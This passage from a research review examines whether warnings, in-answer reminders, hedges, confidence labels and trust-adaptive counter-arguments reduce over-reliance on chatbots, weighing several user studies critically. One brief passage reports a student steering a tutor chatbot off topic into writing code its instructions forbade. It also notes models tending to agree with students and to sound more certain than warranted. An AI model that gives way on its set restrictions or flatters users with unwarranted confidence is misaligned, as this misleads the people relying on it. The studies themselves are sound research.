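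Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings are among the easiest remedies for organisations to use but had the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies they reviewed. They are more hopeful about information that directs people's doubt towards particular risks, such as descriptions of where a system tends to fail. Their conclusion about general warnings is fair but adds little independent evidence, because it rests partly on the medical students' trial and the experiments with articles.

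Doubt can begin with something odd in an answer or with the kind of question. A reader might notice that two figures in an answer contradict each other, or might check every citation because chatbots often invent them. The second habit could protect a novice even when an answer looks plausible. ChatGPT's line instead tells people to check what is important. But an important answer, such as the emergency telephone number, can be almost certainly right, while an unimportant one, such as the colour of a vehicle in an obscure film, is probably wrong. Checking important answers limits the damage from errors, but it doesn't help people predict where the errors will be. None of the studies in the review compared error-prone topics with safer ones, so it is unknown how much people adjust their doubt to the topic without help.

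### Why organisations use the line, and who answers for mistakes

OpenAI says it tells users to check answers because its models still make mistakes. The Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT as second opinion, not primary source* quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, saying the company will keep advising people to double-check answers "until we are provably more reliable than a human expert across all domains". At the time, OpenAI put the error rate of GPT-5, its main model, at about 10%.

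At that error rate, it matters a great deal whether people respond to a warning by checking answers or by rejecting them. If they accepted a quarter fewer answers of every kind, as in the worked example near the beginning, they would get about 11 fewer questions right per hundred. Checking would avoid most of this loss, but nine out of ten successful checks would only confirm the chatbot's answer, and people may reasonably tire of checking.

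A warning may also help reduce an organisation's legal liability, although Blanchard and colleagues think this protection is limited. They cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a British Columbia tribunal. Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the website.

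The decision suggests that a company can't easily avoid responsibility by saying that customers could have checked. Having the correct information on its own website didn't excuse the airline, so a general line advising customers to check probably wouldn't protect a company much better. This is an inference, because the airline's defence, as the review describes it, didn't depend on such a line. The case also concerned a business answering questions about its own services, so it doesn't settle what OpenAI would owe someone who asked ChatGPT about an airline's rules.

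Courts have treated lawyers differently. Judges in several jurisdictions have penalised them for filing AI-invented citations without checking them. Lawyers have a professional duty to check and the training to do it, which most airline customers lack. Even so, a public database of legal cases involving AI hallucinations, which Blanchard and colleagues cite, had 1,434 entries by May 2026. The total doesn't measure how often warnings fail, because it leaves out errors that lawyers caught before filing.

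Companies also advertise the products they warn people about. Blanchard and colleagues argue that promoting a tool as reliable can suppress the doubt that a disclaimer is supposed to create. The US Federal Trade Commission imposed a $193,000 penalty on DoNotPay for claiming, without evidence, that its chatbot was equivalent to a human lawyer. It is uncertain how much such claims raise trust. In the experiment with articles, the passage praising AI had no detectable effect on trust, but a single paragraph in a survey is weak evidence about the effect of an advertising campaign.

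## Reminders written into each answer

A chatbot can also include the caution in its replies, directly after the advice, where users who never look at the line under the chat box will still see it. Researchers at the University of Toronto have tested such reminders twice, on students doing coursework and on paid crowd workers. The results are a little more encouraging than those for ChatGPT's standing warning, but the statistical evidence in both experiments is weak.

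### A tutor that lowered marks

Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, gave a GPT-4 chatbot tutor to an upper-year database class at a Canadian university. Its hidden instructions were to give hints and clarifications but no direct solutions. Students could use it on an assignment about locking protocols, which stop several users from changing the same data at once. The assignment earned bonus marks towards the course grade. Of the 219 students on the course, 199 completed it, and 188 of those used the tutor.

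These students were still learning the subject, but they were not AI novices. On average, they rated their familiarity with chatbots at 5.6 out of 7 and their trust in chatbots' accuracy at only 3.2.

The first question had five options, and more than one could be correct. Students answered it alone and then revised their answer with the tutor's help. Their marks then fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1, while their confidence in the answer rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. Bo and colleagues had not planned this result. The question was hard, and the tutor often explained it badly. The researchers suspect that the question's format added to the problem, because students asked whether, say, option C was correct and the tutor tended to agree.

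The researchers randomly assigned some students a tutor with an extra instruction to end each reply with a disclaimer about its limitations and ask students to be careful about accuracy. GPT-4 wrote the wording each time. One version was "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

| | With reminder | Without reminder | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in marks (out of 1) | −0.05 | −0.14 | 0.06 |
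| Changes made to the answer | 1.04 | 1.26 | 0.19 |
| Change in confidence about the topic (7-point scale) | −0.44 | −0.72 | 0.24 |
| Words per message to the tutor | 26.0 | 22.0 | 0.03 |

Students who saw the reminder lost fewer marks and changed their answers less, but neither difference was statistically significant. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in marks lost runs from roughly zero to 0.18 marks.

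Students who saw the reminder wrote longer messages, but this was the only significant difference across the seven or more outcomes Bo and colleagues tested. Even if the reminder had no effect, seven independent tests would produce at least one significant result about 30% of the time.

Bo and colleagues conclude in their abstract that reminders "may effectively mitigate learners' overreliance" when the tutor is wrong. The "may" is fair, but "effectively" is too strong. Later in the paper they write that reminders improved students' performance, although students who saw the reminder still lost marks. In their paper comparing remedies, they cite the classroom experiment as finding that a disclaimer reduces over-reliance, without mentioning that the result was uncertain.

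If the benefit is real, it probably did not come only from students changing fewer answers. Students without the reminder lost about 0.11 marks per change. At that rate, making fewer changes would explain only about 0.02 of the 0.09-mark difference, so students with the reminder must also have made better changes. They might have checked the tutor's claims against their lecture notes, or their longer messages might have got better answers. Having to mention its limitations may also have made GPT-4 explain things more cautiously throughout its replies, in which case the two groups received different advice as well as different endings.

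### Showing students the tutor's instructions

The same experiment tested whether it helps to tell students what the tutor is meant to do. Before opening the chat, one group read the tutor's full instructions and another read a short summary of its goals and restrictions. The rest read a text on an educational topic. Everyone had to stay on the page for at least 20 seconds.

Neither the instructions nor the summary detectably affected marks or how many answers students changed. This isn't surprising, since both mainly described the tutor's purpose and the topics it would refuse to discuss. A student who knows that the tutor gives hints instead of solutions still doesn't know how often the hints are wrong.

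Students' confidence in the answer rose after they used the tutor, but it rose less among those who had read the full instructions than among those who had read the unrelated text (p < 0.05). Bo and colleagues suggest that knowing the tutor's goals and restrictions moderated students' expectations. This explanation is doubtful, because the summary also described the goals and restrictions, and they report no such effect for it.

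Both texts also raised students' expectations of the tutor before they used it. Students who read either one raised their ratings of its helpfulness by 0.36 points, compared with 0.03 for those who read the unrelated text. After using the tutor, they lowered their ratings by 1.28 points and the other students lowered theirs by 0.83, which left the two groups with nearly the same ratings.

Students who read the full instructions were more likely to put the question into their own words in their first message, instead of pasting it in. *Impact of Guidance and Interaction Strategies for LLM Use on Learner Performance* (Kumar, Musabirov and colleagues, 2023) had also found that structured guidance reduced copying of assignment questions. Rewording a question may make a student think about it, but it did not visibly improve marks here. Disclosing the restrictions also let some students test them.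 One reported taking the tutor completely off topic and making it write code, which the instructions forbade.

No student mentioned the reminder when the researchers asked for comments afterwards. Students wanted information about accuracy, such as overall statistics, a percentage for each answer, or references to the course material. Some preferred not to be responsible for checking at all. One wanted a guarantee "that any mistakes are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me", whereas a reminder to double-check leaves the checking to the student.

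### Three remedies on logic questions

Most of the tutor's help on the first question in the classroom experiment was poor, so the experiment couldn't show whether the reminder also made students reject good advice. The later experiment could test this because it gave crowd workers both right and wrong advice. Bo and colleagues randomly assigned 400 people to one of four kinds of advice from GPT-4o and analysed the results from the 397 who passed the attention checks. Each person answered two logic questions from the Law School Admission Test and estimated the number of beans in two glass jars. They answered each question alone before seeing the advice.

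One group saw plain advice, which recommended an answer and explained it. A second saw the same advice followed by a fixed reminder to verify the information and adapt it to their problem, because the chatbot might not know the full context. The third group's advice had uncertain words highlighted in red and slightly uncertain words in pink. GPT-4o had given the red words a probability below about 37% and the pink words one below about 61%. The last group got advice that only implied the answer. For the logic questions, it argued for an option without stating it, and for the jars it stopped just before the final calculation.

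The table gives the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. A ratio of 1 again means no discrimination.

| Advice | Over-reliance | Under-reliance | Ratio | Time spent on the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 1.17 | – |
| With reminder | 44% | 29% | 1.62 | About the same as plain |
| Highlighted | 38% | 48% | 1.35 | Longer |
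| Implicit answer | 37% | 42% | 1.54 | Longest |

All three remedies lowered over-reliance. With highlighting and the implicit answer, people also rejected more of the right advice, which suggests that they had mostly become less willing to take any advice. People rejected less of the right advice only with the reminder, which was also the only remedy that raised the ratio significantly (p = 0.04). People were 10 percentage points more likely to follow right advice than wrong advice when the advice was plain, and 27 points more likely when it included the reminder.

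That result is less certain than it sounds. Neither of the two changes that make up the higher ratio was significant on its own. Bo and colleagues also compared three remedies on two tasks, using a threshold of 0.05 for each comparison, which makes it more likely that at least one remedy would appear to work by chance.

The published p-values also appear to be one-sided, so they include only chance differences in the same direction as the observed one. For instance, one rate in the jar task stayed at 0.80 with highlighting, and the p-value for that comparison is 0.5, whereas a two-sided test would give a value near 1. A two-sided test would roughly double the reminder's p-value of 0.04, putting it above the usual threshold of 0.05.

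The data also don't show that the reminder worked better than the implicit answer. The implicit answer's improvement was not significant (p = 0.09), but the two ratios were very close, at 1.62 for the reminder and 1.54 for the implicit answer. Blanchard and colleagues' review fairly summarizes the remedies as reducing over-reliance in some settings but generally failing to improve appropriate reliance.

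None of the remedies detectably improved people's final accuracy. Overall, accuracy rose from 36.0% before the chatbot's advice to 46.1% after it. People would have reached 62.1% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the chatbot's.

By a rough calculation, highlighting raises scores only if the chatbot is right less than about 42% of the time. Out of 100 people who get right advice, about 64 start with a wrong answer. Highlighting lowered their rate of switching by 14 percentage points, so about 9 fewer of them end up with the right answer. Out of 100 people who get wrong advice, about 36 start with the right answer. If they respond like everyone else who disagreed with wrong advice, highlighting stops about 6.5 of them from abandoning it. By the same method, the implicit answer helps only if the chatbot is right less than about 57% of the time. Few people would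 keep using a chatbot that was wrong that often. The reminder would help at any level of accuracy, if its apparent effect on both right and wrong advice is real.

If the reminder helped, it probably did so by making people reread the argument. It asked them to verify the information, but the researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources. It also warned that the chatbot might lack context, although each logic question contained everything needed to solve it. In ordinary use, where people can look things up, a reminder might help more, or it might help less because looking things up takes more effort than rereading a paragraph.

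### Why the jars gave a different result

For the jar task, Bo and colleagues measured reliance at three thresholds for the weight of advice: moving at all toward the chatbot's number, moving more than halfway to it, and adopting it almost exactly. Each cell in the table gives over-reliance, then under-reliance. Advice counted as good if it was closer to the true number than the person's first guess.

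| Advice | Any movement | More than halfway | Almost exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85% / 9% | 61% / 20% | 32% / 53% |
| With reminder | 78% / 9% | 53% / 26% | 21% / 61% |
| Highlighted | 77% / 7% | 58% / 20% | 23% / 70% |
| Implicit answer | 57% / 33% | 45% / 55% | 33% / 66% |

No remedy reliably improved the ratio at any threshold. The reminder significantly reduced over-reliance only when people had to adopt the chatbot's number almost exactly to count as relying on it, and the share who rejected good advice also rose, though not significantly. Highlighting made people hesitate to adopt the suggested number in full, and under-reliance at that threshold rose significantly, from 53% to 70%.

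The implicit answer did the most harm. It cut over-reliance considerably, but the share of people who didn't move more than halfway towards good advice rose from 20% to 55%. (The published p-value for this change, 0.17, looks like a misprint, since the smaller rise from 9% to 33% has a p-value below 0.001.) People only had to divide one number by another to learn the chatbot's estimate, but many apparently didn't. Large moves were about as likely to be towards bad advice as towards good.

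Bo and colleagues suggest that the advice about the jars was too long and detailed. Some people may have skipped to the number at the end, and others may have ignored the whole calculation. The researchers think the reminder slowed people down just enough on the logic questions to interrupt a habit of agreeing, while the implicit answer required more work than people thought the advice was worth.

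Another likely reason is that the logic advice was easier to check. A person told to think again about a logic question can reread the passage and may find the flaw. The advice about the chickpea jar, which held 403 chickpeas, contained no arithmetic errors. One version assumed a jar 10 cm high and 6 cm wide and arrived at 544 chickpeas, and another assumed 12 cm by 7 cm and arrived at 887. An attentive reader might notice that both ignored the air between the chickpeas, but nobody could easily check the assumed dimensions against a photograph.

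People also had to judge the advice against the error in their own guess, which they didn't know. If one participant guessed 150 chickpeas and another guessed 380, advice of 250 would be good for the first and bad for the second, but neither could tell without a fair idea of the true number. A reminder can't give them that knowledge. People new to a subject are in a similar position when they ask a chatbot for a figure they can't estimate themselves.

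The difference between the tasks may also be partly chance, since each had only two questions. For the jars, the nearest equivalent to switching to the chatbot's option on a logic question is adopting its number almost exactly. By that measure, the reminder raised the ratio from 1.45 to 1.91, about as much as on the logic questions. But the gap between following good and bad advice grew only from 15 to 18 percentage points, compared with 10 to 27 on the logic questions. The evidence that the reminder improved judgement is therefore weaker for the jars, but the experiment doesn't show that the reminder works for one kind of task and fails for the other.

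### Confidence after a wrong decision

People also rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale, before and after seeing the advice. On the logic questions, confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice (wrongly following or wrongly ignoring it) than after a right one (p = 0.02). Within individual groups, this pattern was significant only in the one with highlighting. The highlighting was meant to show uncertainty, but it did not prevent people from becoming surer of their mistakes and may have encouraged it. People may have taken the unmarked text as a sign that the chatbot was certain, although the experiment did not test this.

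In the reminder group, people who switched to the chatbot's answer gained significantly less confidence when the answer was wrong than when it was right. No other group showed this difference reliably. In the jar task, confidence was linked to good decisions only in the implicit-answer group, possibly because people who skipped the calculation knew they had passed up help.

People rated the plain advice highest for helpfulness, accuracy and how confident it made them. Highlighting lowered all three ratings significantly. A company guided by customer satisfaction would therefore use none of these remedies. People who often used chatbots rated the advice more highly than people who rarely did, but they did not follow it any more or less.

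Participants spent about as long on advice with a reminder as on plain advice. Highlighting added time to both tasks, and the implicit answer took nearly twice as long on the jar task, so extra time did not in itself make people better judges. The reminder is also easy to add because it doesn't require access to the model's probabilities or changes to the advice.

### Whether people stop noticing

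Participants in the comparison saw the reminder four times. Someone who uses a chatbot every day might see it thousands of times a year, and any benefit could fade through habituation, the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring. Hospital staff experience a form of habituation called alarm fatigue, in which they learn to ignore monitors that keep sounding for no good reason. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in chatbots, cites a 2016 paper on habituation to computer security warnings, *From Warning to Wallpaper*, by Bonnie Brinton Anderson and colleagues.

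No known experiment measures habituation to chatbot reminders. Bo and colleagues raise this possibility in both of their papers but did not test it. They expect fixed reminders to work best for new users and for chatbots that people use only occasionally, such as a tutor for one course. Such reminders would therefore suit AI novices, who have seen few of them. The comparison included both daily users and people who rarely or never used chatbots, but Bo and colleagues don't report whether the reminder affected these groups differently, which could have provided a small clue about habituation.

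Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, claims to have found habituation to disclaimers but did not measure it. In the survey, 52 people rated short texts with a disclaimer above, a disclaimer below or no disclaimer. For texts about AI, people rated the influence of a banner at the top at 3.11 out of 5, compared with 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. Todkar takes this as evidence of banner blindness, the habit of ignoring anything that looks like a standard notice. But people who saw no disclaimer can't have felt its influence, so their rating suggests that the question wasn't measuring influence. The survey also didn't track how responses changed with repeated exposure. More interestingly, one respondent commented that they felt more confident in the AI because the disclaimer made it seem aware of its limits. A reminder in the chatbot's own voice might have this effect more often than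 a line written by the company, but nobody has compared them.

*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) is a field study that comes closer to everyday use. For two weeks, 45 frequent chatbot users had a browser extension that sent each exchange to a separate language model for review. A small label under each reply showed whether the review had found a problem, such as overconfidence or possibly invented information, and users could click on it for an explanation. Nearly all of them reported being more aware of the risks, but this did not necessarily lead to discernible changes in their behaviour. The explanations were specific to each exchange, partly because Elangovan and colleagues expected people to tune out vague, repeated warnings. The result therefore suggests that a reminder may change little even when people still notice it, and is not evidence of habituation.

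Some evidence from schools suggests that a warning can change what people do, at least at first. In a classroom experiment with 252 pupils, Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning about AI fallibility increases help-seeking in a math intelligent tutor*, found that pupils sought more help after learning that the program's teaching character could make mistakes. But seeking more help from a tutoring program doesn't show that pupils relied on it less, and could mean they relied on it more.

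People might also notice a reminder but ignore it because they have learned that checking usually confirms the answer. Bo and colleagues suggest varying the wording, as GPT-4 did for the database students, or showing the reminder only when errors are especially likely. New wording might keep people's attention, but only selective reminders could direct them to doubtful answers, and only if the system can identify when it is likely to be wrong.

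A proper test would compare people using a chatbot with reminders to people using one without over several weeks of ordinary use, and would include a few known errors at the beginning and end. If the reminder's effect faded, rewording it in the final week could help show why. The new wording should restore the effect if people had stopped noticing the reminder, but make little difference if they had learned that most answers are right. The test should also count how often people reject right answers, because a reminder they no longer notice would also stop causing those rejections.

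## Stating how sure the system is, and adjusting to the user's trust

Selective reminders depend on knowing which answers are doubtful, and the model's own confidence is one possible guide. A chatbot can show its confidence by highlighting individual words, which Bo and colleagues tested on the law school questions, or by attaching a statement to the whole answer, such as "I'm not sure, but" or a "high confidence" label.

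### The gap between the model's confidence and the user's

When a language model chooses among options A to D, it gives each one a probability. The probability of its chosen option tends to be higher when the answer is right, but users normally see only the text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared these probabilities with people's estimates of how likely the model was to be right. They describe two gaps between people's confidence in the answers and the model's own confidence. The calibration gap is how much less closely people's confidence matches the model's accuracy, and the discrimination gap is how much less well it separates right answers from wrong ones.

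The main experiments had 301 participants in the United States. Some judged answers to multiple-choice exam questions from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others judged short trivia answers from a small version of GPT-4o. For the trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". Each participant read 40 answers with explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, without seeing the model's probability.

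To measure calibration, Steyvers and colleagues sorted the answers into bands of similar confidence and averaged the differences between confidence and accuracy across the bands, giving more weight to bands with more answers. An error of 0 is perfect. They measured discrimination with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1. Each cell below shows the calibration error, then the AUC.

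| Answers judged | Model's own probability | People, ordinary explanations | People, wording matched to probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, exam questions | 0.104 / 0.751 | 0.264 / 0.589 | 0.150 / 0.694 |
| PaLM 2, exam questions | 0.154 / 0.746 | 0.291 / 0.602 | 0.225 / 0.652 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.141 / 0.781 | 0.165 / 0.593 | 0.111 / 0.689 |

With ordinary explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. On the exam questions, they also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy. On the trivia questions, people's confidence was nearly as well calibrated as the model's, but the gap between people and the model in telling right answers from wrong ones was no smaller. Correcting people's general impression of a chatbot's accuracy would therefore not be enough to show them which answers are wrong.

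It is unclear why the explanations sound more certain than the model's probabilities warrant. Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible causes but tested neither. One is that developers train models on human preferences, and people prefer detailed, convincing explanations. The other is that once a model has produced an answer, the most likely continuation may be text that supports it.

### Matching the wording to the probability

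Of the 301 participants, 179 saw reworded explanations that began with some form of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some versions had a long explanation, some a short one, and some only the answer and the statement of confidence. People's estimates followed the wording closely, whichever model had produced the answer.

The researchers had assigned the wording at random, regardless of the model's probability. To estimate the effect of honest wording, they kept only the ratings where the wording matched the probability. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" for probabilities up to 65% and "sure" for those above 75%. Both gaps narrowed, as the last column of the table shows.

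This was a simulation, and no participant used a chatbot that hedged only when its probability was low. UC Irvine (2025) announced that models "can be trained" to give explanations that help users gauge uncertainty, but the researchers had not trained a model to do this. They also chose the cut-off points that gave the best results. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the AUC for GPT-3.5 fell from 0.694 to 0.649, still above the 0.589 for ordinary explanations. The benefit might be larger in real use, because people who found a chatbot's hedges informative could learn to give them more weight.

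Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words, the short ones 34, and the bare statements about 9. Across the three models, the AUC, a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with bare statements, and the analysis favoured there being no difference. Jones and colleagues similarly found that an argument for a wrong answer persuaded far more people than the answer alone.

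Participants also gave their own final answers to the exam questions, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Matching the wording to the probability did not make their answers more accurate, because people who learned that an answer was doubtful usually didn't know a better one. A novice in that position needs to look the matter up or ask someone, but the task called for an answer based on their own knowledge and the model's response.

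### "I'm not sure, but" in a medical search

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 American crowd workers eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. One group had no AI, and the other three saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in 2023, and the researchers selected the questions so that half the answers were wrong.

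One of the three AI groups saw answers without hedges. Another saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", on half of the answers, and the third saw an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The hedges were as likely to appear on right answers as on wrong ones, so participants couldn't use them to tell which answers to reject.

The first-person hedge significantly lowered overall agreement with the AI, from 80.9% with plain answers to 74.8%. It also raised accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%. The impersonal hedge lowered agreement to 77.6% and raised accuracy to 67.9%, but neither change was significant. The table separates right AI answers from wrong ones. For the group without AI, it shows how often people's own answers matched the AI's.

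| Group and type of answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |
| Plain answers | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% |
| First-person group, other answers | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal group, other answers | 94.8% | 67.2% |

These figures suggest that the first-person hedge made people reject many more wrong answers and hardly any more right ones, though they come from an exploratory analysis and are weaker evidence than the overall results. The difference is surprising because the hedge was placed at random, but checking could explain it, since someone who checks a right answer will usually keep it. People in the first-person group reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of the others.

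People in the first-person group also accepted fewer of the wrong answers that had no hedge (56.4%, compared with 67.0% in the plain group). Seeing some hedges may have made them more careful with every answer. People in the impersonal group seem to have been more careful only with the hedged answers. Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person wording works better, but they found no significant difference between the two wordings in agreement or accuracy.

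Hedging some answers could also backfire if people took unhedged answers as guaranteed. One participant wrote, "If the AI seemed confident I assumed he was correct most of the time." On average, though, people accepted unhedged wrong answers no more often than the plain group did.

People without AI were the most accurate, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising because the AI was wrong half the time. Plain answers raised accuracy by 10.6 percentage points when they were right and lowered it by 31.7 when they were wrong. If people behaved the same way at any level of AI accuracy, plain answers would help only if more than about 75% of them were right. By the same rough calculation, that threshold would be about 57% with first-person hedges on half of the answers.

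The first-person hedge had a commercial drawback, because it made people less willing to use the system. Willingness averaged 2.91 out of 5 with that hedge, compared with 3.25 for plain answers and 3.36 for the impersonal hedge.

### Confidence labels on logic puzzles

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested what happens when an AI's stated confidence does or doesn't match whether its answer is correct. In their answer-first experiment, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles with five options each. A scripted "AI" gave advice that was right on half of the puzzles, while people in a pilot study had solved about 26% unaided. Each piece of advice was labelled as high, medium or low confidence.

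On eight puzzles, the confidence label matched the quality of the advice, with high confidence for a right answer and low confidence for a wrong one. On seven, the label was misleading, with low confidence for a right answer and high confidence for a wrong one. On the other five, it was medium. Accuracy rose between people's first and final answers by 20 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) when the label matched, but by only 2 points (0 to 4) when it was misleading.

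People were more likely to follow advice labeled high-confidence than advice labeled low-confidence, whether the advice was right or wrong. By a rough conversion of the published odds, people who started with a right answer gave it up for wrong advice about a third of the time when the label was high-confidence, and about an eighth of the time when it was low-confidence. People who started with a wrong answer switched to right advice about 60% of the time with a high-confidence label, and less than a quarter of the time with a low-confidence one.

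Most of the 20-point gain therefore came from people accepting correct advice. The gain is measured from people's first answers, so someone who keeps a correct answer despite wrong advice adds nothing to it.

The fitting labels in the study by Fregosi and colleagues marked every right answer as high confidence and every wrong one as low confidence. The misleading labels did the reverse. The paper calls the fitting labels "well-calibrated", but they were closer to perfect discrimination. A system that is right half the time could attach "50% sure" to every answer and be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone choose between answers. Real systems fall somewhere between the fitting and misleading labels, so the 18-point gap is an upper estimate of what better labels might achieve on puzzles like these.

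Everyone in the experiment saw advice with a label, so the experiment doesn't show whether labels are better than no labels. The fitting and misleading labels also appeared on different puzzles, in a fixed order, so differences between the puzzles may account for some of the result.

Participants found the advice more useful when its confidence label was high (2.48 out of 4) than when it was low (1.87). They preferred a system that sounded sure, as did the participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

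### How well models can identify their own errors

A user who knows nothing about a subject and has only the chatbot's stated confidence to go by can't tell right answers from wrong ones any better than that confidence distinguishes them. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right, and hedges on 10 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. A user who checks every hedged answer will catch 10 errors. The other 10 errors will be among the 80 unhedged answers and will look as certain as the 70 right ones.

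That hedge has an AUC of about 0.69, roughly what people achieved with GPT-3.5 when the wording matched the model's probabilities. Precise percentages have the same limit, even when they are perfectly calibrated.

Recent models still vary widely in how well they state their confidence. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 of them for their confidence on 200 questions and graded the replies with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored best (0.103) and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored worst (0.367). The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better. Larger models and more reasoning generally helped. Two models scored better than the human tester, but several scored worse than a baseline that guessed at random with suitably low confidence.

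Models small enough to run on a personal computer can be much worse at stating how sure they are. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong. A user would learn almost nothing from the confidence such a model states.

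On very hard problems, even a strong model's forecasts of its own success are only moderately informative. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, for which it estimated at least a 50% chance of success. An audit removed 13, and the model attempted the other 87. Its forecasts had an AUC of 0.714, slightly below that of GPT-3.5's probabilities on exam questions. The comparison is harsh on the newer model, because success on research problems is much harder to forecast and excluding problems with forecasts below 50% makes the rest harder to rank.

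A model may contain more information about its errors than its stated confidence shows. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* describes research by Miao and Ungar, who found that a model's internal signal for whether an answer is right was separate from the signal for the confidence it expresses. Training can bring the two closer together. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), rewarding justified confidence and penalising confident errors led a model to state much lower confidence when it was wrong, without making its reasoning less accurate. This training helps with errors the model already has some sign of, but the model has no basis for hedging if nothing inside it distinguishes an invented fact from a real one.

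### Counter-arguments for people with high trust

People can also misuse accurate confidence figures. In one setting of *Adjust for Trust*, Tejas Srinivasan and Jesse Thomason gave lay people advice on science questions from a simulated AI whose confidence percentages exactly matched how often it was right. When participants disagreed with the AI, they still accepted 34.8% of its wrong answers and rejected 40.7% of its right ones.

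Srinivasan and Thomason found that how often people wrongly accepted or rejected an AI's advice depended on how much they trusted it at the time. Doctors diagnosing written cases accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its right diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

They tested a remedy called trust-adaptive help, which changes the explanation according to the user's level of trust. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after every question. If the rating was 4 or lower, the next piece of advice came with an argument supporting it. If the rating was 9 or 10, it came with a counter-argument, which gave one or two reasons why the advice might be wrong. For ratings in between, participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence.

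With the simulated AI, counter-arguments significantly reduced over-reliance when users' trust was high, for both lay people and doctors. Showing them every time worked less well. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust did worse if they always saw counter-arguments than if they never saw any. People may stop reading a caution that comes with every answer, as Bo and colleagues feared would happen with reminders.

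Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. In a separate test, forcing users to pause for ten seconds when their trust was high reduced over-reliance, even though they got no new information. Showing an "AI is thinking" message when trust was low did not help. Participants shown the supporting explanations had to wait 15 seconds before they could answer, so the extra time may explain part of that effect too.

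To test the method with a real language model, Srinivasan and Thomason had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, answer each science question ten times with its reasoning written out. They used the most common answer as the advice and the share of attempts that gave it as the stated confidence. They took the supporting argument from an attempt that gave that answer and the counter-argument from one that didn't. Thirty people received this adaptive help, and another 30 received only the advice and confidence.

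| Moments compared | Measure | Advice alone | Adaptive help |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust (9 or 10) | Over-reliance | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Low trust (0 to 4) | Under-reliance | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| High or low trust | Over-reliance plus under-reliance | 83.5% | 68.2% |
| High or low trust | Accuracy of final decisions | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The third row suggests that showing trusting people reasons for doubt and distrustful people reasons for belief improved their judgement, rather than only moving both groups towards the middle. If people follow right and wrong advice equally often, the two rates add up to 100%, so a total of 83.5% means they followed right advice 16.5 percentage points more often than wrong advice. With adaptive help, the difference was 31.8 points. The improvement is less certain than the number of decisions might suggest, because each person contributed many of them and the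 published table gives no significance tests.

The system also had no counter-argument to show when all ten of its attempts gave the same wrong answer, so a trusting user saw only that answer, with a confidence of 100%.

Giving users with low trust a supporting argument carries a different risk, because the argument can be persuasive even when the advice is wrong. For the simulated AI, the researchers told GPT-4o to write a convincing case for every option, including the wrong ones. Under-reliance fell without an equal rise in over-reliance, but people learned the right answer after every question, which could have made them suspicious of the arguments. Users without that feedback might be easier to mislead. The next section covers experiments on explanations and sources.

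### Whether a product could measure trust

A chatbot could ask users to rate their trust after every answer, as the researchers did. Asking doesn't seem to change behaviour much. In a comparison using the simulated AI, over-reliance was 34.8% among people who rated their trust and 37.2% among those who didn't. But few people would keep rating their trust during ordinary use, and the participants had an unusually good basis for their ratings because they learned after each question whether the AI had been right.

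Estimating trust from behaviour is less intrusive but has so far worked poorly. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five methods, including the AI's accuracy over the last five questions, a running score that gave more weight to recent results, and a statistical model trained on 45 earlier sessions. In 30 new sessions, the correlations between estimated and reported trust ranged from 0.25 to 0.51. None scored above 0.5 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of high-trust (or low-trust) moments a method finds with the share of its detections that are correct. A chatbot using these estimates would often show counter-arguments to the wrong people.

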